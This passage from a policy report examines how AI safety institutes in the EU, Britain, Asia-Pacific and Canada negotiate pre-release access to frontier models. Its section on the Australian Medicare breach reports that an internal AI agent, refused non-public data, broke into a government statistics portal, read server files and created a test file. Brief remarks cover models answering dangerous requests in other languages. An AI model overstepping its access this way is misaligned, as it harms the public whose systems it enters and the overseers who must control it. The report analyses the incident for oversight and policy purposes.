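The commercial explanation fits OpenAI best. The company could look cooperative while its rival was facing criticism over Mythos, and sharing one model with officials probably had few drawbacks. The European market mattered less to Anthropic than its size would suggest, because the company was keeping Mythos from nearly everyone and had few European sales of that model to lose. The Commission could have put pressure on Anthropic over its other products, but there is no public evidence that it did.

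The need for American permission explains the delay better than it explains Anthropic's offer, which came before the June directive. The restrictions then made the offer harder to carry out. The exclusion from Mythos 5.1 also seems to have been Washington's decision, or at least one Anthropic made with Washington in mind, because no organisation outside the United States had that model. But ENISA received GPT-6 Astra, so Washington either allowed some sharing or didn't control all of it.

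Lobbying, helped by the approach of enforcement, most likely won the EU an offer, and American restrictions and disagreements over terms then probably delayed it. It is hard to tell how much the size of the market contributed, because the EU had both its market and its legal powers whenever it negotiated.

The American government can also retaliate against the EU for using its powers. After the EU announced in July an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price". A Commission official considering a fine on OpenAI or Anthropic has to expect a similar response.

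### Dependence or vindication

Daniel Privitera, who founded the Berlin non-profit KIRA, told Politico in April that Europe had no plan for securing access to frontier models. The Decoder similarly concluded from OpenAI's offer in May that European regulators depended on companies volunteering access, and that Europe's lack of its own frontier developers made this worse.

Regnier took the opposite view of the same offer, saying the situation showed "once again that the EU was right to pass the legislation" it had, including the AI Act. This doesn't convincingly explain how the EU got access, because OpenAI's offer was voluntary and the Commission couldn't yet enforce the Act. Regnier has a better case if he meant that the EU needs legal powers because it can't count on such offers. The August requests support that argument, since the Commission got answers from developers that had no standing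 agreement to share information with it.

But answers about a model don't replace access to it, and in 2026 the EU still depended on developers, and sometimes on the US government, for early access. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Lena, 2026) describes a Hungarian proposal for the EU to put its own safety teams inside frontier laboratories. These teams could see models during development, when the Act is weakest, but most of the laboratories are in the United States. EU ministers discussed AI safety on 1 December, and Hungary's minister called for an international agreement, according to *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact* (UA.News).

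## How smaller institutes sought access on their own

The EU had a law to support its negotiations, but the institutes in Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada and Australia mostly had to ask for access. Between October 2025 and October 2026 their governments signed agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but there is no public evidence that any of these gave an institute a frontier model to test before release. In Singapore's case, the developer said openly that its agreement didn't provide for such access.

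### What the agreements promise

| Date | Government body | Developer | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Japan's institute | Anthropic | Sharing information on evaluation methods |
| April 2026 | Australia's industry department | Anthropic | Technical exchanges with the Australian institute |
| May 2026 | Singapore's digital ministry | OpenAI | Mainly the use of AI in the economy |
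| May 2026 | Japan's institute | OpenAI | Exchanging views on evaluation and cybersecurity |
| June 2026 | Singapore's media and communications authority | Microsoft | Joint test methods, and ways to reach frontier models |
| June 2026 | South Korea's institute | OpenAI | Evaluation methods and Korean-language tests |
| June 2026 | South Korea's science ministry | Anthropic | Korean-language safety tests and cyber threats |
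| October 2026 | Singapore's digital ministry | Anthropic | Technical exchanges on evaluation, without priority access |

The Japanese agreements offer the least. According to Japan AISI's *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました。* (2025), the institute and Anthropic agreed to exchange information and best practices on how companies evaluate their models' capabilities and risks. The agreement with OpenAI is vaguer. Its stated aim, according to Japan AISI's *米OpenAI社とMOCを締結しました。* (2026), is to "explore opportunities for cooperation", and the two sides agree to exchange views. Both announcements are summaries, so the full texts may contain more, but Japan AISI would probably have mentioned early access to Claude or GPT if it had won it.

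South Korea's institute signed an agreement with OpenAI in June 2026. Digital Today, a Korean technology news site, reports that the two will share knowledge about testing in high-risk fields and develop tests that reflect Korean language and society. They left the specific tasks and schedule for later talks. The Korea Times' *Korea becomes 4th country to forge AI security alliance with OpenAI* (2026) describes this as OpenAI's fourth such partnership, after those with the United States, Britain and Japan.

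The count combines very different agreements. Under the American agreements of August 2024, NIST expected access to each company's major new models before and after release. As publicly described, the Japanese and Korean agreements create an expectation of further conversations but not of access to further models.

The Australian Government (2026) published the full text of the memorandum it signed with Anthropic on 1 April. The memorandum provides for "technical exchanges and collaborations" with bodies including the country's AI Safety Institute. It has no clause on unreleased models, and the parties call it a statement of intent without legal effect. Anthropic (2026) also said it would share findings as part of its work with the institute. These could be useful, but the institute can't check a developer's findings about a model it doesn't have.

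The clearest evidence comes from Singapore. Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of policy for the Asia-Pacific region, said in October that the company's memorandum with the government covers testing and evaluation but gives Singapore no priority access before commercial release, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic works to bring frontier AI models ‘on soil’ in Singapore*. At the same launch event, Anthropic co-founder Benjamin Mann seemed to suggest earlier access, saying that work with institutes like Singapore's helps people understand new models "as they're being developed", according to CNA's *Anthropic opens Singapore office, signs AI safety agreement with government*. Sellitto's account is more reliable because he was describing the memorandum's terms.

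Singapore made its most direct attempt at earlier access through Microsoft. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) signed a memorandum with the company on 12 June to explore ways to get frontier models for safety and security testing, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI*. IMDA argued that earlier access would let trusted partners strengthen their defences. TechNode Global reports that IMDA and Microsoft will draw up a policy framework for "trusted access" to such models.

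Microsoft is an odd partner for this purpose. IMDA acknowledged that the company isn't a leading developer of frontier models in the way OpenAI or Anthropic is, though it has its own models and sells access to theirs through its cloud service. Microsoft can make released models easy to test, but it presumably can't share OpenAI's next model without OpenAI's consent.

### What governments offered in return

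The published terms contain few concessions by governments. Australia's memorandum expressly gives Anthropic no preference in public contracts, grants or regulatory decisions. Anthropic promised to follow the government's expectations for data centres and to explore expanding in the country.

In several cases the developer offered funding or access to its models. Anthropic announced A$3 million in partnerships with Australian research institutions alongside the memorandum. In South Korea, Anthropic (2026) promised access to Claude for up to 60 university researchers. OpenAI committed more than S$300 million to Singapore's AI sector, according to Frontier Enterprise's *Nvidia boosts Singapore's embodied AI capabilities*. MDDI, Singapore's digital ministry, describes the agreement as a joint initiative called "OpenAI for Singapore" in *Singapore signs first Memorandum of Understanding with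 OpenAI* (2026).

The developers seem to have wanted customers and goodwill, with safety cooperation as part of a larger package. The timing supports this. Anthropic announced that it had signed with Japan's institute the week it opened its Tokyo office, and it did the same in Seoul and Singapore. It has no immediate plans for a core research operation in Singapore. This doesn't make the safety work insincere, but a developer that mainly wants to sell to a country has no particular reason to give its institute a model before customers get it.

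Singapore had more to offer Anthropic than most countries. Anthropic ranks it second of 121 countries in Claude use relative to population. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models* reports that GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, first invested in the company in September 2025 and led a US$30 billion funding round in February 2026. If investment reliably led to early access, Singapore should have had it by October 2026. But GIC invests for returns and may never have raised the subject on the institute's behalf.

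India is not a member of the Network, according to the July 2026 membership list in Japan AISI's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）について* (2026), but it is a large market. Anthropic has an office in Bengaluru and a partnership with Tata Consultancy Services, which is giving Claude to 50,000 of its employees in 56 countries. India also hosted an international AI summit in February 2026, where South Korea's science minister discussed cooperation with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Commercial ties like these give many people in India access to released models, which is different from giving a government tester early access.

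### Canada after the Tumbler Ridge shooting

After a shooting in Tumbler Ridge on 10 February 2026, Canada obtained a more specific promise than an exchange of views. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account eight months earlier for misuse connected with violence, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*. The company later admitted that its systems had failed to stop the shooter from opening a second account.

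Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, called OpenAI in for meetings that month. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president for global policy, then wrote to him and copied the ministers of justice and public safety. In early March, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed to several steps in a call with Solomon. iPhone in Canada's *OpenAI Commits to Stronger AI Safety Standards for Canada* (2026) reports that these included a direct contact with the national police, a report on how the company identifies high-risk offenders, and an examination of its models by the Canadian institute, which would then advise the government.

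On 10 April Solomon said the institute had gained access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was writing a report, according to Narcity's *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026). He probably meant the company's procedures for dealing with dangerous users. If so, Canada learned when OpenAI bans someone and when it calls the police, which is what it most needed to know after Tumbler Ridge. The institute would learn very little from those procedures about what the next model can do. The March promise to let the institute examine models was broader, but nobody has said publicly that it covered unreleased ones.

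Canada had leverage because it could embarrass OpenAI and might have regulated it, even though the company is based in California. But that leverage came from one event, and the concessions mostly concern the same event, so Canada would find it hard to turn them into a right to access every new model.

Canada's institute also depended less on early access than Britain's, because funding research is a large part of its work. The Government of Canada's *Question Period Note* describes ten projects announced in June 2025, on subjects such as misinformation and keeping models in line with human values. A university team can do most of this research with models already available.

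### Agreements with Britain

Three of these governments also approached the UK institute, which had the access they lacked. Under the Government of Canada's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK*, the two countries arranged staff exchanges, and the UK institute agreed to share its priority access to British research computers for joint projects. In July 2025 the Government of Canada (2025) announced $1 million for the UK institute's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

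Singapore's agreement dates from November 2024 and covers research and international standards, according to MDDI's *New Singapore UK Agreement to Strengthen Global AI Safety and Governance*. Australia's came in May 2026. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) says the two countries aim to share information on emerging capabilities and on good ways to test AI systems. It describes the Australian institute as still "being established", six months after ministers announced it.

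An institute can learn a lot this way by copying British methods, borrowing people who have tested unreleased models, and perhaps hearing in general terms what is coming. It can't expect access to the models, or much detail about them, if the UK institute has promised developers confidentiality. The UK institute also had no early findings on Mythos 5.1 to pass on.

### Testing models that anyone can get

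Much useful testing, such as testing in local languages, doesn't require a developer's permission. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in Korean or Malay, or produce text that only a local reader would recognise as inflammatory. Testers can find many such failures with an ordinary account.

South Korea's science ministry plans to work with Anthropic on misuse risks in a Korean-language context and on attacking autonomous agents to find their weaknesses, according to Digital Today. Anthropic has worked with Singaporean institutions since 2023, including on a project that red-teamed its models in English, Mandarin, Malay and Tamil. The Centre for Future Generations may have meant this work when it credited Singapore with red-teaming a frontier model, but The Business Times doesn't say that any of the models were unreleased.

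Local-language tests also give smaller institutes something to bargain with. The UK institute was useful to developers partly because it had private tests that they couldn't run themselves. A good set of Korean tests, written by people who know which insults and scams are current in Seoul, could be useful for the same reason.

These tests are poorly suited to finding the most serious dangers, because someone seeking a model's help to make a biological weapon can ask in English.

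Japan's institute has put much of its effort into helping companies test what they build. It has published guides to red-teaming, evaluation and incident response, and runs working groups on subjects including healthcare and robotics. A hospital that builds an assistant on someone else's model can only find out whether the assistant mixes up patients' records by testing the assistant itself. Early access to the underlying model would hardly help with that. But even a careful hospital may build on a model that has a hidden flaw.

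Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, allow much deeper tests. An institute can fine-tune them, remove their safeguards and study their internals without a developer's permission. Even the UK institute hasn't reported getting all of that access from OpenAI or Anthropic. But large models need expensive computers, and the institute may learn little about a more capable model that a developer keeps on its own servers.

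Testing public models is probably the most realistic option for Kenya, the Network member with the fewest resources. The UK institute's Inspect software is free, and a few Swahili speakers with a modest budget could test a public model in ways that a San Francisco company might not think of. They would still need salaries and equipment, but a national frontier model would cost far more, and an agreement with a developer would be of little use without staff to act on it.

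### Testing and building domestic models

South Korea also has AI developers of its own. When its institute opened in November 2024, its head, Kim Myuhng-joo, said it would support local AI companies and help them reduce risks that could hold them back abroad, "rather than working as a regulatory body". The Korea Times (2024) reports that 24 organisations, including the technology companies Naver, KT and Kakao, joined a consortium to work with the institute on research, policy and evaluation.

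These companies are based in South Korea, so its institute has a better chance of early access to their models than to OpenAI's. That access would give its staff practice in testing to a launch deadline. But it is awkward to ask an institute to make domestic companies more competitive and also to publish bad news about their products. A clean result for a Korean model also gives the government no information about what Claude can do to a Korean power station.

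South Korea's government is trying to narrow the gap in capability. 국가인공지능전략위원회's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), the national AI strategy committee's plan for 2026 to 2028, aims to make the country one of the world's top three AI powers. Its 12 areas of work include computing infrastructure, talent and securing a domestic supply of AI models. A separate project to build independent foundation models completed its first round of evaluations in January.

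A capable domestic model would protect a country against losing access to foreign ones. When the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners in June 2026, a country with its own model could have used it to keep essential services running. If the model were near the frontier, the national institute would also have a frontier developer under its own government's authority.

But building domestic models as insurance takes years and doesn't help a government learn what foreign models can do. South Korean officials seem to know this, since the science ministry kept asking for access to American models while it paid for Korean ones. Even Naver, one of the country's leading AI companies, has deployed Anthropic's coding tool throughout its engineering organisation. Singapore has a smaller version of the same policy, with a public research institute updating MERaLiON, a domestic model, while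 the government signs agreements with American developers.

### Powerful models for defence

Some reports of access to the most powerful models in 2026 are accurate but concern using the models rather than evaluating them. In late May, South Korea's science ministry said it had "secured access" to OpenAI's latest models by joining GTAC, the company's programme for governments. The Asia Business Daily's *Korea Becomes Third Country Globally to Join OpenAI GTAC* reports that members use the models to prepare for cyberattacks. Japan joined at the same time as South Korea, and the United States and Canada had joined earlier.

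The Korean body in charge is the Korea Internet & Security Agency, which handles cybersecurity. At the same meeting, the ministry asked OpenAI for a separate relationship with the AI institute, covering safety assessments and joint research. OpenAI agreed to consider it, and the June memorandum followed about three weeks later. The institute's job is to test models, but it got an agreement to share methods, while the cybersecurity agency got models.

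These priorities may be sensible for a government worried about attacks. If OpenAI's terms allow it, the agency could tell the institute what it learns about the models' hacking skills.

South Korea had less success with Anthropic's Mythos. Officials, including Kim and a cybersecurity agency director, met Sellitto on 11 May, according to The Asia Business Daily's *MSIT and Anthropic Discuss 'Mythos' Issues* (2026). As of 27 May, no Korean company or institution belonged to Project Glasswing.

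Anthropic widened access to Mythos on 2 June, and a Korean company may have gained access then. The Miami Herald relays a WIRED report linking SK Telecom, Korea's largest wireless carrier, to Anthropic's advanced-access programme. The American government was worried at the time about ties to China, which SK Telecom denied having. If SK Telecom did have access to Mythos, it was presumably to protect its own systems.

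Anthropic announced its memorandum with the science ministry during the week of 15 June, just after the American directive of 12 June. When it promised to cooperate with that government on safety, it therefore couldn't legally give the country's citizens its two best models.

DBS, a Singaporean bank, uses Claude for software development, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic opens office in Singapore, partners with government on AI safety*, but that is an ordinary commercial product and no evidence that the bank has Mythos. Anthropic also says it is working to bring its frontier models "on soil" in Singapore, without giving a date. Local hosting may please customers who want to keep their data in the country, but it gives the institute no extra access unless the terms include testing.

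Singapore's cybersecurity agency responded to Mythos Preview in April by telling companies to install security updates and require more than a password for logins. The agency didn't need access to the model to give this advice, which is good against any capable attacker.

### The Medicare breach in Australia

In the early hours of 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes the agent as an internal one without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The agent read parts of the server's program files and settings, listed the server's files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records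 or personal information.

The company had recorded the incident by 12 August. It emailed the government on 10 September, using an inbox where members of the public report security problems, and nobody noticed the message until the next afternoon. Australia's AI Safety Institute and the prime minister's office didn't hear about the breach until nine days after the email.

Earlier in September, the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had met Altman in California to discuss working together on OpenAI's most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026). OpenAI had by then known about the breach for several weeks but still hadn't formally told his government. Australia had high-level political access to the company but no working channel for urgent information like this. Its April memorandum was with Anthropic.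 A similar relationship between the institute and OpenAI might at least have given the security team a better contact to email about the breach.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October, after Altman declined to appear. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that he promised to notify affected organisations immediately in future, to review agents' tests back to November 2025 and to monitor new models more closely during training. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI also told the inquiry it would welcome mandatory reporting of such incidents. Kwon agreed that the government might never have discovered the breach without the company's email.

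None of these reported commitments gives the Australian institute a model to test. Kwon promised to tell governments sooner about what OpenAI's agents had already done, which would have helped in this case.

The usual early access probably wouldn't have prevented the breach, because it typically comes shortly before release and this agent was still internal when it opened the Medicare files. To catch the problem, an outside tester would have had to start much earlier and examine both the model and how the developer contained its agents.

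The breach moved the Australian government towards legal powers. On 10 November the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review and announced a new AI safety regulator. Mint's *How Australia Plans To Regulate AI Amid Global Safety Concerns* says the regulator will be able to impose significant penalties, and Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* adds that it will evaluate models independently.

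It is uncertain how far this will go. UA.News' *Австралія розгляне обов’язкове повідомлення про інциденти з ШІ*, relaying The Guardian, lists six obligations for AI companies that the Australian government has agreed to consider, including a duty to allow independent evaluation. Neither account says that evaluation would have to happen before release, and if the duty is loosely worded, a developer could satisfy it by allowing evaluation of a model already on sale. The government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

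## Whether hosting developers explains who gets access

Britain, Japan and Australia don't host the headquarters of OpenAI or Anthropic. Japan and Australia haven't announced early access to any model, which fits the idea that access depends on hosting developers. But over about two years, Britain's institute tested both companies' models before release. Either Britain counts as a host for some other reason, or it got access because of something other than hosting.

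### What a government gains from hosting

News reports disagree about whether Britain hosts a frontier developer. The Indian Express says Britain is not home to any major one, while TIME notes that Google DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, still has its headquarters in London. Both descriptions are defensible, because a company can have its head office, researchers and computers in different countries. Each of these gives the local government different powers.

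The location of a parent company's headquarters matters most, because the government there can give the whole company orders. Sixteen companies accepted this distinction between headquarters and other offices when they signed voluntary safety commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an unofficial copy of the text, defines a company's home government as that of the country where it is headquartered. Nine of the 16 companies were American and none was British. Google signed for the whole company, so under the commitments even DeepMind's home government is the American one.

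The companies also promised to consider outside test results where appropriate, for example from independent evaluators, their home governments, and "other bodies their governments deem appropriate". The wording is loose, but a natural reading gives a home government some say over which other official bodies should test. If that reading is right, American developers had accepted two years before the disputes of 2026 that the US government might have a view on whether the British government should have access to their models.

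A research base gives a government much less power. Ministers can offer the company visas, public contracts and quick planning decisions, or threaten to withdraw them, but the company can move its researchers, and ministers usually want it to stay. In a December 2025 press release, *AI to accelerate national renewal and growth*, UK ministers celebrated Google DeepMind's plan to open an automated laboratory in Britain for discovering new materials. British scientists would also get priority access to use, but not to evaluate, the company's existing tools, such as one for analysing DNA.

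Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, called DeepMind "a firm with roots on both sides of the Atlantic", according to ITPro's *Google DeepMind partners with UK government to boost AI research*. She meant this as praise, but those roots also explain why Britain has limited authority over the company.

Data centres probably give a government even less leverage. City AM's *Google DeepMind partners with the government on AI innovation* reports that in 2025 Google opened the first British data centre that it owns and operates. A British court could presumably order Google to shut it down, which would inconvenience customers, but a data centre that serves customers mostly runs models that are already on sale.

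Investment can even reduce a government's leverage. Google promised £5 billion for British AI infrastructure and research in September 2025, and a government that wants the money has a reason not to annoy the company. Peter Kyle, Kendall's predecessor, said during the 2024 election campaign that he would "require" leading companies to share their safety tests. According to TIME, the government had reportedly delayed its plans to regulate AI by February 2025 as it tried to align itself with the Trump administration.

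### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Hosting a developer's research base does not appear to guarantee a country early access to its models. Google DeepMind has such a base in Britain, and in early 2024 it was the only one of four leading developers reported to have given the UK institute a model before release. A year later, however, it made the institute wait for access.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and offered it to all its free users within days. In early April a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company had tested the model before release, but mentioned only "internal development evaluations" and "assurance evaluations". According to PauseAI, a campaign group, Google didn't answer Fortune's direct questions about whether the UK institute had taken part. Google published a short safety document 22 days after the release and a fuller one on 28 April, which mentioned outside testers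 but didn't name them.

In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter organised by PauseAI. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, quotes the company's reply that its models undergo rigorous checks, "including by U.K. AISI", and that Gemini 2.5 was no exception. Google told TIME that it had shared the model with the institute only after the launch on 25 March, although the reply suggests that the checks came before it.

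This is good evidence because the company had no reason to invent an embarrassing fact about itself. The company didn't say how long after the release the institute got the model.

Google said the safety report was missing because the March release was "experimental", and that the full report would follow with the production version. A company that calls a release experimental can claim to have tested a model before deployment even when millions of people are already using it. The parliamentarians asked Google to define deployment as the point when the public can use a model. They also asked it to name the government bodies that tested each model and give the dates, which would settle most arguments about early access.

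That summer OpenAI, which is based in San Francisco, gave the UK institute GPT-5 before release, whereas a developer in London hadn't given the institute early access five months before. This is the reverse of what premise 2 predicts.

Google then changed course. In November 2025 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and two colleagues announced in *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* that the company had "provided early access to bodies like the UK AISI", but they didn't say how early. In December Google signed a memorandum with the institute. Isaac and Larter (2025) describe it in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* as an extension from testing into joint research, with access to Google's "proprietary models, data and ideas". They also write that Google has tested its most capable models with the institute since November 2023. That can be true of Gemini 2.5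 Pro even if the institute tested it only after release.

DeepMind was in London both when Google withheld Gemini 2.5 Pro and when it shared Gemini 3, so its location alone can't explain the change. The letter might explain it. Joseph Miller, who runs PauseAI's British branch, said the campaign had focused on Google because it was close by, though other companies had apparently broken promises too. Hosting a research base may therefore help a country get access indirectly, by giving its campaigners and politicians a nearby company to pressure. The wider deal between Google and the government, which included the memorandum, could also explain the change, as could the institute's additional eight months of experience.

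Having DeepMind based in Britain did not put the UK ahead of the US in 2026 either. When Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, it said it was taking part in the US government's voluntary process for access before release, according to BOL News' *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks*. Twelve days later, the public learned that the UK institute was testing Argon.

### Developers in France, Canada and South Korea

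Mistral, Cohere, Naver and Samsung offer a clearer test of the hosting explanation. All four signed the Seoul commitments, and each is headquartered in a country with its own institute: Mistral in France, Cohere in Canada, and Naver and Samsung in South Korea. Each of these governments has full legal authority over the companies it hosts, which Britain lacks over DeepMind.

The commitments alone don't show whether any of these companies has given its home institute access to a model before release. Naver joined the South Korean institute's consortium in 2024, which would make early access easier to arrange, but a company can collaborate on research without providing that access.

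If Mistral gave the French institute every model two weeks early, that would support a narrow version of premise 2, in which developers favour their own governments. It wouldn't explain why Anthropic favoured Britain. If Mistral gave the institute no early access, hosting would look like a weaker explanation, but there could be other reasons. France's institute only started in January 2025 and may not have been ready. Mistral also lets anyone download many of its models, so testers lose less by waiting for the release.

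South Korea has two developers of its own, but its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic don't promise early access to those companies' models. So hosting developers doesn't automatically let governments test each other's companies. At best, it helps a government test the companies in its own country.

### Other explanations for British access

Being first probably mattered. A TIME article carried by DiscountMags describes Britain as the first country to reach this kind of agreement with the frontier developers. Japan's institute opened only three months after Britain's, but by then eight months had passed since the companies made their promise to Sunak, and his taskforce had been hiring for most of that time.

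Money is harder to assess, because published figures for the UK institute count different things:

| Institute | Amount | Date of figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | £100 million | 2023 | Initial public funding, not an annual budget |
| UK institute | £360 million | May 2026 | Government backing, over an unstated period |
| UK institute | £66 million | November 2026 | Funding per financial year |
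| US centre | $10 million | 2024/25 | Early annual budget |
| US centre | $10 million | November 2026 | Annual allocation |

The TIME article said Britain had around ten times the American budget, but it compared Britain's initial £100 million with one year of American money. UK AISI's website gives an annual figure of £66 million, which allows a fairer comparison. At the exchange rate The Star used in May, that is $88 million, nearly nine times the American allocation and a little more than the ratio La Nación reported. The UK institute also lists priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing, which doesn't appear to be part of the £66 million.

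So money can't explain the US centre's access to models. Money could still be necessary for a foreign institute, which has to offer a developer something. Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) calls the UK institute the only well-resourced one. If that is right, we can't tell whether money alone is enough, because there is no other well-resourced institute to compare it with.

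Speed matters as well as skill, because a slow tester's results arrive too late to use. In spring 2026 the UK institute's testers took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. A developer would rather learn of such a weakness from the institute than from the news.

Google chooses specialist outside testers for "their domain expertise and experience in conducting model evaluations", according to its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). The report doesn't name the testers, so this criterion may not apply to government institutes. It may also leave out political reasons, which few companies would admit to. If Google does apply the criterion to institutes, selecting for experience would favour those that already have access.

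Security could also explain much of the difference in access, but outsiders have the least evidence about it, because a developer that thought an institute was careless would be unlikely to say so publicly.

Trust through hiring is the explanation hardest to separate from hosting. CEPA noted that the UK institute recruited from DeepMind's London laboratory, and one of its research directors, Pawan Mudigonda, used to work for the company. Having a research base nearby therefore helped Britain build the institute, whose skill is offered as a rival explanation for its access. But proximity wasn't essential to recruitment. The institute's vice-chair, Jade Leung, came from OpenAI, and the head of its red team is an American who turned down a career in San Francisco.

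A sales office doesn't help in the same way. Anthropic has offices in Tokyo, Seoul and Singapore, but people who sell Claude to banks aren't necessarily good at finding its vulnerabilities.

### Why a developer might admit only a few governments

A developer could have practical reasons, rather than political ones, to keep the number of testers small. Each institute it admits needs accounts, briefings, a version of the model with reduced safeguards, and staff to answer its questions and read its report, all in the busiest weeks before a launch.

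CEPA counts ten founding members of the Network and newer institutes in Germany, Brazil, Israel and China. If supporting each of these 14 institutes took one engineer a week, one launch would need 14 weeks of work. Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 only 12 weeks apart, so at that pace the engineer would never catch up. The US centre is one of the 14, and its requests are the hardest to refuse.

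The benefits also shrink with each additional tester. A second set of hacking tests will mostly find what the first set found, though an institute with an unusual skill, such as testing in Korean, could still find something new.

The risk of a leak also rises with every institute a developer admits. If each institute independently had a 1% chance of leaking a given model, a developer that admitted 14 would face about a 13% chance of a leak. The 1% figure is hypothetical, and a careless institute could be far more likely to leak.

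A company may worry more about setting a precedent than about either of these. If it gives Canada's institute access, Australia can reasonably ask why its own institute has to wait. An American company that admitted 13 institutes and refused the Chinese one would have to explain the refusal to the Chinese government, and possibly explain to the US government why it had admitted so many. Working with just the US and British governments is easier to defend, if only because the company has done it for years.

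CEPA also warned that companies could face overlapping tests with conflicting standards. A Google Public Policy Fellow wrote the piece, so her concern for the companies isn't surprising, but the problem is real. If one institute wants a launch delayed and another is satisfied, the developer has to decide which to follow.

Companies' wish to save time and avoid leaks explains why there are few testers better than it explains which institutes they are. A company with only those aims could have chosen Singapore in 2023. By 2026, the same aims favoured institutes that already had access.

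### Five governments compared

| Government | Hosting | Capacity | Legal power | Access obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Headquarters of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | $10 million a year | Can order developers to cut off users; testing officially voluntary | Before release, under agreements with five developers |
| Britain | Google DeepMind's London base | £66 million a year, over 100 technical staff | Institute has no regulatory power | Before release for many models, but not Gemini 2.5 Pro or Mythos 5.1 |
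| European Union | Mistral's headquarters | 38 people in the AI Office's safety team | Since August 2026, can demand access to models on the market and fine developers | GPT-6 Astra, timing unclear; Mythos 5 after release |
| Japan | Anthropic's Tokyo office | Budget unclear | Institute has no regulatory power | Exchanges of information; OpenAI models for cyber defence |
| South Korea | Headquarters of Naver and Samsung | Tentatively 10–20 billion won a year | Institute not set up as a regulator | Exchanges on test methods; OpenAI models for cyber defence |

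The table rules out some simple explanations. Budget alone doesn't determine access, or the US centre would get models later than Britain. Having any developer at home doesn't determine it either, or South Korea would have done better than Britain. The EU has the strongest legal power to demand a model, but its cybersecurity agency had to negotiate for Mythos 5 and got it late. Being a US ally isn't enough, since Japan and South Korea are both allies.

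Comparing the five governments can't show which of the remaining explanations is right. Britain started early, had a well-funded and skilled institute, belonged to Five Eyes, and had DeepMind's researchers nearby. Five governments are too few to separate the effects of at least five possible causes. The most useful comparison would be a country with an equally good institute and no developer nearby, but no such country exists.

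Refusals are also rarely made public. Japan's institute announced at the start that it would rely on evaluations from abroad, so it may never have asked for an unreleased model. Its lack of access therefore doesn't show that a developer turned it away.

Changes within one country are better evidence than differences between countries, because most things about the country stay the same. Britain's access changed between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3, although it hosted DeepMind throughout. The UK institute's access apparently changed again during the dispute of autumn 2026, although its skill didn't change much. So neither a local research base nor a skilled institute guarantees early access.

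### ENISA's 93 days

Anthropic launched Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, and the European Commission confirmed ENISA's access 93 days later, on 10 September. An institute that had received the model two weeks before launch would have had it 107 days before that confirmation.

The delay looks worse next to Anthropic's release schedule. Mythos 5 was the company's latest Mythos model for 84 days, until Mythos 5.1 came out on 1 September. The Commission confirmed ENISA's access nine days later.

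The 93 days had several overlapping causes, not only the EU's lack of a frontier developer. The American directive arrived on the fourth day, while the two sides were still arguing about terms, and Anthropic had limited the model from the start, almost exclusively to American organisations, according to Boursorama's *L'UE peut enfin accéder à Mythos* (2026). Because these causes overlapped, nobody can say how much of the delay each one caused. The wait may also have been shorter than 93 days, because the Commission announced that testing was under way without saying when it had begun.

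A developer might hesitate to give a model to a body that could later fine it, so the UK institute's lack of regulatory power may have made developers more comfortable working with it. But ENISA still waited for access, even though it can't fine Anthropic either.

### Getting access and blocking it

A foreign institute gets early access to an American model only if the developer is willing to share it and the US government doesn't block it. Skill, money and a record of keeping secrets help persuade the developer but matter much less to Washington, where an alliance or a minister's persistence may count for more. Britain tried to persuade both at once in the weeks before Narayan's October announcement, according to ANI's *Build machines that serve us*.

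The US centre only has to deal with the developer, and the US government can pressure the company if it hesitates. This is probably why the centre, though small and badly funded, gets models that its larger British counterpart sometimes doesn't. A country can therefore get early access either by hosting a developer's headquarters or by having a capable institute, but the developer's home government can block the second route.

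Other governments have little power to block access in return. The EU can order a developer to withdraw a dangerous model from the European market, but the US centre could go on testing it. Britain could try to apply its own export controls to work done at DeepMind's London offices, but Google could probably give American testers access from California. Developers can also shut out any foreign institute themselves, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta reportedly did to Britain's in early 2024 without any known request from the US government.

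France presumably has the same kind of authority over Mistral that the United States has over Anthropic, and could order it not to share a model with the Americans. But the effect of such an order would depend on how good the model is, and as long as American developers have more capable ones, the US centre would lose little.

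## Whether the network has two tiers

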